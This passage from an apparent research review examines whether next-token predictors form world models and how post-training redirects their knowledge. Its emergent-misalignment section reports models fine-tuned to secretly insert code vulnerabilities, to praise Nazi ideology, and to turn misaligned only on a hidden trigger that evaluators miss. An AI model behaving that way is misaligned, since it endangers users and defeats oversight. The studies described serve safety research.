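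The comparison is poor evidence for that. Both networks learned by next-token prediction, and neither received a reward for winning. They also trained on very different amounts of data, about 140,000 championship games versus more than 20 million random ones. In theory, a model should need to know more about the board to predict an expert than to predict a random player. If two boards allow the same moves, a random player is equally likely to make a given move on either board, but an expert may prefer different moves on each.

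The championship network had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, which could explain the gap by itself. But the two collections also differed in style of play, so comparing these two networks can't show how much size and style each mattered.

Work on chess also suggests that a model can play a game well and still represent the board. Karvonen's best chess model learned only by predicting the next character of game records. It played at an Elo rating of about 1500, roughly the level of a club player, and Karvonen found evidence that it computed the state of the board.

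### How a model extrapolates

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network has a world model by giving it a small amount of data about a new task and examining how it generalises. If the network's knowledge is organised around the true state of the world, it should generalise in terms of that state. They call the test an *inductive bias probe*, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

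In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and a function φ maps each input x to its state φ(x). The researchers randomly label each state 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 examples with these labels, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. They look at which inputs receive the same prediction, because with random labels a prediction about a new state can't be right or wrong.

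The test produces two scores. In the formulas below, m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, and the probabilities are over datasets and pairs of inputs:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the network *respects* state, meaning that it gives the same prediction for inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* states, meaning that its predictions for inputs in different states are not always the same. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both are needed because a network that gave every input the same prediction would respect state perfectly but distinguish nothing.

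In the earlier room example, the network should make the same prediction for two descriptions of the same locked red room. If it ignored wall colour, it would also always make the same prediction for locked red rooms and locked blue rooms, which would lower its D-IB.

### Accurate orbits and false laws

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, which produced 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

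In Newtonian mechanics, the future of such a system depends on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the strength of this force as

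$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The transformer saw the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and predicted the rest badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its predictions followed. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple nearest-neighbour method used the true states instead, the search found the correct law for all five samples.

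The test is harder than it may seem because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the transformer had almost no way to learn from its original training data. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the model only had to work out how force changes with distance. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too failed to recover Newton's law.

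### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that part of the failure came from the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The vectors that represent these tokens start out random, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are at first no more alike than those for distant ones. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the true coordinates from the trained vectors, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate forces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer might have stored a better map in a form that a linear probe misses.

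Their repair adds three inductive biases:

- *Spatial smoothness* means that nearby positions have similar representations from the start. The simplest way to get this is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- *Spatial stability* means that small errors don't build up as the network extends an orbit from its own predictions. Adding random noise to the past positions during training makes the network learn to correct such errors.
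- *Temporal locality* means that the network can use only the most recent positions.

Newton's laws explain why a very short context can be enough. If a planet has position r(t) and acceleration a(t), then for a small time step Δt

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The last two positions show how the planet is moving, and the force determines how that motion changes.

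With a context of two positions, Liu and colleagues could recover the force from the network's activations almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. With a context of 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but they could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the longer context seems to predict as Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the orbit and continuing along it.

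Transformers can therefore represent Newtonian forces, but prediction alone doesn't make them do so. The networks with longer contexts made more accurate long-range predictions but represented forces less precisely. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next year, but not what would happen if a rocket pushed it off course.

The reply also doesn't settle whether this knowledge transfers to new tasks, because its evidence comes from linear probes rather than fine-tuning on such tasks. Every sun in its simulations had the same gravitational strength, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' main experiment varied tenfold in mass.

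### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. They pretrained a transformer on 20 million games, after which its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They compared it with an identical transformer that learned each new task without pretraining. They also fine-tuned both on three questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs.

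| Test on Othello | No pretraining | Pretrained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting state (R-IB) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing states (D-IB) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining made the transformer no better at respecting state and clearly worse at distinguishing states, yet it greatly improved the answers to all three questions. The probe's random labels show which boards a model treats alike when it has little data, whereas any useful information about the board can help a model answer the questions. A model can therefore have learned a great deal about the board without organising its knowledge around the full board.

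The D-IB score is probably lower because the models distinguish less between different boards that have the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards and found that the pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal next moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. All five types of network they tested had the same tendency. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

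In a randomly played game of Othello, the legal moves completely determine the probabilities for the next token, so merging two boards that have the same legal moves does not increase the loss at that step, as the cross-entropy decomposition predicts. But a disc that makes no difference now may determine which moves are legal several turns later. A network that kept only the information required to predict the next token would lose track of that disc, but Othello networks mostly keep track of it.

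### How later tokens shape earlier features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why. The name "next-token prediction" suggests that each position in a sequence serves only the token after it. In fact, training adds up the losses at every position and changes the weights along the gradient of the total, which is the direction that affects the total loss most. For the activations at any one position and layer, this gradient has three parts:

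$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which can draw on the current position through attention, and it trains the network to compute something now that it will need later. The shared part doesn't pass through the activations at the current position. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the network tends to compute it at others too.

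To measure these effects in Othello, Rofin and colleagues separated squares that affected the legal next moves from squares that didn't. Linear probes recovered both kinds, but recovered the relevant squares better, especially in deeper layers. The researchers then retrained the network and estimated how much each part of the gradient had contributed to its representation of the squares. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part had no clear effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.69 to 2.74. The intervals were 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part, so both helped the network learn to represent squares that didn't yet affect the legal next moves.

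These results fit with those of Vafa and colleagues. A trained network represents facts that don't affect the next token, but less reliably, because one of the three sources of learning is missing. Some of the knowledge an agent needs for a new goal may therefore be only weakly represented.

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, and blocked the pre-cached part of the gradient in some of them. Blocking it raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Those models still learned grammatical features such as parts of speech almost as well, so mainly the more complex properties of the text depended on later tokens. On one artificial task that required two layers of attention to work together, models without pre-caching failed completely.

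### Seven tasks on one map

Predicting ordinary text involves many kinds of questions about the world, whereas predicting Othello moves involves only one kind of question about the board. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied the effect of training a model on more kinds of questions. Park used a flat map of 5,075 real cities and seven geometry tasks, which included finding the distance between two cities, finding the angle formed by three, and deciding whether one city lies inside the area enclosed by several others. Park trained a small transformer to predict text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`. The model never saw coordinates, and the cities' ID numbers were random.

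Networks that each learned a single task arranged the same cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, and the compass-direction task produced separate clusters. In most cases, a linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates. This is another example of the limits of probes, since the networks differed greatly in ways the probe didn't measure.

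Park then trained networks on two or three tasks each, compared those that had no task in common, and scored how similarly they arranged the cities on a scale from 0 to 1. In the later layers, the score levelled off at about 0.85, well above the scores for single-task networks. In a network that learned all seven tasks, a standard method for summarising data revealed a recognisable world map without any training on coordinates. A network could not learn one task, deciding whether two line segments cross, on its own, but could learn it alongside any other task.

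Park connects this convergence to the idea that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Value equivalence works similarly, which suggests that the variety of questions in the data matters as well as the choice between prediction and reward.

Even with a shared map, the network couldn't always add new places to it. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the seven-task network on problems that included them. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances.

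Training on distance alone also produced the representation that differed most from those of the other tasks, and Park calls such tasks *divergent*. Fine-tuning on distance and another task together often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the better of the two alone. A probe's errors in locating the new cities were nearly ten times larger when the training included distances. A network that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed the cities as accurately as any others, so their location doesn't explain the errors. Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in parts of the network that the other tasks didn't use, but describes the evidence as correlational.

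Knowledge from broad pretraining may serve many tasks, while a fact learned later through a single task stays tied to that task.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Developers can change the training objective instead of the data. Teoh and colleagues encourage belief states with next-latent prediction, which adds a loss for predicting the network's own next hidden state. They tested it on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. On familiar kinds of route, networks chose legal turns 100% of the time whether or not they were trained with the extra loss.

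The two networks differed on harder tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with an accurate map should continue both in the same way. The ordinary network did this in 65% of cases, and the network trained with the extra loss did in 71%. When the researchers forced frequent random detours, 85% of the ordinary network's routes were valid, compared with 95% for the other network. The extra loss also made the hidden states more compact, reducing their effective dimension from 160 to about 53. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning several steps ahead, it raised accuracy from 33.1% to between 54.8% and 58.7%, depending on how many steps ahead the loss covered.

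The benefits nearly disappeared in ordinary language modelling. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The best version of their method averaged 59.21% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.82% for ordinary next-token prediction, and was slightly worse at predicting similar text. They suggest that larger models might benefit more. Varied text may also provide much of what the extra loss adds, or multiple-choice benchmarks may not measure the benefit.

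### Large language models

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, and each learned from only one kind of sequence. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and it had to predict the strength at the rest. They told the model that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers it had to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

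The models had presumably read Newton's law many times in training. Because the masses don't change within a solar system, the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and one of the ten examples would have been enough to find the constant. So the models seem to have known the law but failed to recognise when to use it, or to carry out hundreds of calculations. They had also been through extensive post-training, so they were not pure predictors, and all three date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

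Other work on large models is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that a language model's activations contain a map of the world. Vafa and colleagues mention experiments in which large language models combined scattered pieces of information from their training data and applied the result to new tasks. These experiments matter more here because they show models using information as well as encoding it.

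Rofin and colleagues' account of the gradient applies to transformers of any size that predict text from left to right, although the balance between its three parts may vary. They removed individual features from Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, and measured the effect on the next token and on later ones. The features that had an unusually large effect on one or the other were often related to computer code or the formal structure of text.

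Specific scores from the small experiments are much less likely to carry over to large language models. An Othello network can merge different boards with little harm to its predictions because it is trained only to predict the next square, whereas a large body of text may describe the same situation from many points of view. Park's results suggest that this variety should lead to more widely shared representations, though Park cautions that it is unclear whether the results extend to large models and natural data. Text also contains explanations, so a language model can learn the law of gravity from a written statement of it, while the orbit model would have had to infer the law from positions alone.

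## Whether the knowledge can be turned to a different goal

A model may fail to use what it knows when its task changes, as the large language models seem to have done in the planetary-force test. The main ways to give a pretrained model a new goal are to change the prompt, let a separate planner use the model's predictions, or train the model a little further.

### Conditioning by prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest method, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain why this should work by comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process that turns events into training text, from people writing things down to developers collecting and filtering web pages. The prompt is text the camera has already shown, and the model predicts what else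 the camera would show in a world where that text exists.

If w is a state of the world, c the prompt and y a possible continuation, an ideal predictor gives

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_w P(w \mid c)\,P(y \mid w, c), \qquad P(w \mid c) \propto P(w)\,P(c \mid w)$$

The prompt makes some states of the world, and therefore some authors, more likely than others. Given the opening of a defence lawyer's speech, a model continues with arguments for acquittal. It uses the same knowledge of the law to continue a prosecutor's speech with arguments for conviction. Hubinger and colleagues think prompts can steer predictors towards different goals in this way. They take the idea from Janus, who called it the *prediction orthogonality thesis*.

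Asking for excellent work isn't enough to get it, though. Suppose 99 out of every 100 documents announcing a proof of a famous conjecture contain a flawed proof. A good predictor will usually continue such an announcement with a flawed proof, even if it could have produced a valid one. Now suppose a careful journal is 50 times as likely to publish a valid proof as a flawed one. If the prompt adds that such a journal published the paper, the odds of a valid proof rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%.

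Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar with a version of GPT-3.5. When they prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They note that nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt. The model had also been trained with RLHF, so it was not a pure predictor.

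### Planning with a fixed model

A planner can use a model's predictions to pursue a separate objective without asking the model to play a character, as in Millidge's factored agent. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes several such systems, including RAP, a 2023 method that treats reasoning as planning and uses the language model as the world model. Others simulate websites for agents that browse the web. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model with fixed weights predicts the outcomes of AI research experiments, and its predictions improve when its prompt includes records of real experiments.

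*Semantic World Models* (2025) separates the goal from the model most explicitly. The model answers questions about what will happen if a robot takes certain actions, such as whether its gripper will be touching a block. A task is a list of questions Qᵢ with desired answers Aᵢ* and weights Wᵢ. In its basic form, the value of a sequence of actions a from an observation S is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the model gives to the desired answers:

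$$V(S, a) = \sum_i W_i\, P(A_i^* \mid S, a, Q_i)$$

Someone could reverse the goal without changing the model by switching the desired answer from "yes" to "no". The method can express any goal that someone can phrase as questions, but it will pursue the goal well only if the model answers those questions accurately.

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a visual world model that lacked the distinctions it needed to push small objects around. It succeeded in under 1% of trials, although a scripted controller with access to the true state could do every version of the task. Probes couldn't recover the positions of the objects or the pusher from the model's representations, which hardly changed in response to actions. After repairing the part of the network that produces those representations, the researchers added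 a small component that turned sentences into goals. Without further training of the world model, the system succeeded in 84% of navigation trials when given a sentence, compared with 100% when given a picture of the goal. When the researchers swapped the named zone with a decoy, the system still went to the named zone.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It trains a model to predict the reward that an AI agent's action will bring, and connects this method to value equivalence. This design loses the flexibility because a planner with a new goal would need new reward predictions.

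These experiments show that a planner can switch between related goals while the world model stays fixed. They are only modest evidence about language models, because the clearest results come from robots and small visual environments, and none of them compares how well the same language model serves two opposed goals.

A planner is also limited by what its model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues describe a diamond in a vault with a camera pointed at it. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the model predicts only what the camera shows, a planner meant to keep the diamond in the vault can't tell a plan that does so from one that only makes the camera show a diamond. The model may internally represent the theft, but the planner has no access to that knowledge.

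### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but Hubinger and colleagues think it may still work like a prompt, by giving the model more evidence about what kind of text to predict than a prompt could hold. They call this idea, applied to RLHF, the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, and consider it plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that training turns the machinery the model uses to predict agents into an agent with its own goal. Even if the hypothesis is true, the same training could make the model predict either a helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful.

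Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known test of how a small amount of fine-tuning affects a model's character, though they didn't design it to give the model a new goal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that contained a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, which the original model had rarely done.

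It also changed in ways unrelated to code. When asked ordinary questions, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful advice or praised Nazi ideology. On a set of eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Control experiments suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not either. The misaligned models, by contrast, still refused most explicit requests for harm.

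A malicious goal can also stay hidden. Betley and colleagues trained some models to become misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger sees only how the model behaves without it. The change of goal depends on the user's message, much like a change made by prompting.

### Capabilities before and after

If a change of goal damaged the model's knowledge, misaligned models should become less capable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this in eight open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They scored the change in each behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase:

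$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

Here r_b is how often behaviour b occurs, M is the original model and M′ is the fine-tuned one. A rise in r_b from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5. The researchers measured capability by averaging the change in scores on science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tests.

| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
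|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability, and four of those six became substantially more misaligned. This supports the view that a model's behaviour can change while its knowledge stays in place. But fine-tuning also reduced the share of coherent answers by at least 12 points in five models, and Ministral's large shift may be partly due to its loss of capability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left most of its unusual architecture untouched.

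The capability tests show that the models could still solve ordinary problems, but not that they could use their knowledge for a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it is a change in the models' character more than in their plans. The insecure code the models wrote is better evidence that knowledge can be redirected. A model has to know something about security to introduce vulnerabilities on purpose, and fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o do so regularly. GPT-4o had most likely already learned what makes code insecure, and the fine-tuning changed how it used that knowledge.

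### Why the change spreads

Emergent misalignment also seems to be evidence against separability. If developers could set a model's goals one at a time, training it on code should change only how it writes code. Two recent studies suggest that the change spreads to other behavior because the model already has a shared representation of character.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in the model's activations reflected the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference were similar for four unrelated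 subjects, including code.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations. The rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The same representation therefore seems to control behaviour on many subjects. But removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so Nadaf did not manage to separate that behaviour from the broad misalignment.

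Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for activations from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so the effect doesn't depend on safety training. Pretraining probably supplies much of the structure that determines which traits change together.

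One possible explanation is that the model treats the fine-tuning data as evidence about its author. Someone who secretly adds vulnerabilities to a stranger's code is probably malicious, and a malicious person gives bad advice on other subjects too. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' account of fine-tuning, but the evidence is mixed. In Nadaf's experiments with insecure code, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as models trained on the malicious one. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that lists of numbers written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after numbers with sinister associations such as 666 are removed, leaving lists from which no human reader would infer malice.

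Whatever the explanation, these results mainly link some behaviours to others. They give much less evidence that behaviour is tied to knowledge, since most of the models in Domingues and colleagues' study kept nearly all their measured capability. The links between behaviours are also weak. In the same study, among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A developer may therefore be able to redirect a model's knowledge easily but have trouble choosing exactly which goals and traits the model ends up with.

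### Goals that appear in human text

The characters that fine-tuning readily brings out are familiar from the pretraining data. Novels, films and essays about AI risk contain many malicious machines, so the model has had plenty of practice predicting them. It is less clear that a small amount of fine-tuning could produce a coherent agent with a goal nobody has written about.

Hubinger and colleagues identify a related limit on prompting. If a model predicts only text that could plausibly exist in the present, no prompt will get it to do something that nobody today could do, even if it has the ability. It will instead predict a failed attempt or a work of fiction. Asking for text from the future might help, but GPT-3.5 seemed to treat such text as something written in the present and given a later date. A model that predicts human writing is also limited to what some conceivable human could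 write, although that could include people more skilled than any in the training data.

This limits a model's skill more than it limits which goals the model can have. People have written about very strange goals, such as counting grains of sand, the goal of Bostrom's imagined agent. If a prompt describes that agent, a model can use ordinary knowledge of beaches and measurement to predict its plans. But few documents record someone competently pursuing such a goal for months, so the model has had little practice at predicting the later steps. A planner with a separate objective avoids part of this problem, because it needs accurate predictions of what actions do, but not of which actions a plausible author would choose.

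### Training an agent to predict

An agent that predicts the results of its actions more accurately should choose better actions, whatever its goal. Several recent training methods rely on this idea. They show a language model a situation and an action, ask it to predict what it will observe next, and reward accurate predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether prediction accuracy explains why such training works.

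The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent has at most 30 steps to complete a task, such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin, and it acts through commands such as "open microwave 1". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, wrote eight predictions for each training situation. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO then made the predictions that scored above the group's average more likely. The model was rewarded for its predictions, not for completing household tasks.

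The researchers trained three versions of the model that differed only in the reward:

- One version received a reward of 1 if its prediction was similar enough to the true next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- Another was scored in the same way against an observation from a different point in the data. These mismatched observations looked realistic but were wrong for the situation.
- The last received a random reward, 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it wrote.

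Afterwards the researchers measured how often each version predicted the effect of an action correctly, and how well it completed tasks. They used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts and c succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts chosen from the n all fail. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is about 3%, pass@8 is about 24% and pass@64 is 100%. Pass@1 measures how reliably an agent does a task, while pass@64 measures how many tasks it can do at least once in 64 attempts.

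### Wrong predictions and better actions

In one version of the test, the prompt listed the possible actions at each step. In the other, the model had to come up with valid actions itself.

| Training | Correct predictions | Pass@1, actions listed | Pass@64, actions listed | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 0.02% | 1.09% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 8.95% | 52.92% |
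| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.52% | 70.80% |
| Random reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 14.34% | 74.09% |

When the actions were listed, training on true observations more than tripled pass@1. Training on mismatched observations produced 89% of that improvement, even though it made the model's predictions much worse than before. Training with a random reward produced 73%. When the model had to write its own actions, the version trained on true observations did worst of the three.

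Much of the improvement seems to come from better habits. When the actions were listed, 63% of the untrained model's steps carried out no action, and about a quarter were repeats. After training, 14% to 20% of steps carried out no action, and about 3% or less were repeats. The trained models also compared possible actions more often before choosing one. In one case, a model trained on mismatched observations reasoned that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and completed the task.

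The random reward contained no information about the household, so the model can't have learned from it how microwaves behave. The improvement must have come mainly from knowledge and skills that the model already had but used badly. This supports the distinction between encoding knowledge and using it.

The reward still mattered somewhat. Che and colleagues also tested shuffling the scores within each group of eight predictions. With true observations and the actions listed, shuffling reduced pass@1 from 37.30% to 28.43%. With mismatched observations, it reduced pass@1 from 34.55% to 31.72%, even though the model's predictions became much more accurate.

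Results elsewhere were similar but less striking. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, training on true observations raised the rate of correct predictions from 36.67% to 71.67%, but pass@1 rose only from 0.73% to 1.65%. A random reward gave a pass@1 of 1.25%. On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites by looking at screenshots, a random reward raised pass@64 from 34.83% to 39.80%, or about ten more of the 201 tasks.

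An agent may still need a world model despite these results. A model trained to give wrong predictions when asked for predictions may still use correct knowledge when asked to act. The untrained model was also small and so bad at issuing valid commands that almost any training in the right format might have helped. The confidence intervals reflect differences between tasks, not between repeated training runs, so some of the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. The results do show that an agent's improvement after training on predictions doesn't prove that better predictions caused it.

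### Predicting the faces of a Rubik's Cube

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) found a much closer connection between prediction and action. They trained small transformers from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. Each network received the colours of a scrambled cube and learned to predict the moves of a shortest solution. The training sequences didn't include the positions between moves, so the network had to infer them.

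Some networks also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either in a separate stage on random moves before they learned the solutions, or at the same time. Linear probes recovered the state of the cube more accurately from these networks. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different cube, these networks were also more likely to choose a good move for that cube.

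All the networks then went through GRPO, with a reward for solving the cube. On the 3×3×3 cube, these were the success rates:

| Training before GRPO | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.71% | 16.92% |
| Colours first, then solutions | 23.50% | 27.94% |
| Colours and solutions together | 25.69% | 29.55% |

The networks that had learned to predict colours started out better and also gained about twice as much from reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues varied only the amount of colour prediction across 41 networks for each cube. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO was 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger one. When the networks with the weakest world models were excluded, it rose to 0.94 for the smaller cube and 0.84 for the larger one.

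The study varied how much correct information the networks received but did not compare correct colours with mismatched ones, so it lacks the control that made Che and colleagues' results surprising. A placebo effect is less plausible here, though, because altering the networks' activations showed that they used their representations of the cube to choose moves.

The two studies' results probably differ because their models lacked different things. Qwen's pretraining text had covered kitchens, and its main problem was turning what it knew into valid actions. The cube networks started with no knowledge, and it is hard to solve a cube without knowing what a turn does to it. More accurate predictions should help most when an agent's main limitation is missing knowledge. That makes broad pretraining valuable for a new goal, but a model may need practice at acting more than it needs further facts.

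Gupta and colleagues found a similar balance within their own task. They split a fixed amount of data between predicting the cube's colours and learning to solve it. The networks that trained longest did best when about an eighth of the data went to predicting colours. A larger share left too little data for learning to solve the cube.

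## What reinforcement learning changes inside a pretrained model

Premise 5 of the argument for goal-general knowledge is that post-training redirects what a model learned in pretraining and leaves most of it in place. To test this, researchers have trained copies of the same model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning, then compared their outputs, weights and activations. Reinforcement learning usually changes the model less than SFT does. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether its changes remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

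### Sample, score, reweight

A policy-gradient update is the basic step of reinforcement learning on a language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response is scored by a program or a reward model (for instance, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong). The algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In GRPO, the algorithm from the household and Rubik's Cube experiments, if response i earns reward Rᵢ, and the rewards for the same prompt have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the response's *advantage* is

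$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set this objective beside the one for SFT. For a single prompt x, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

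$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

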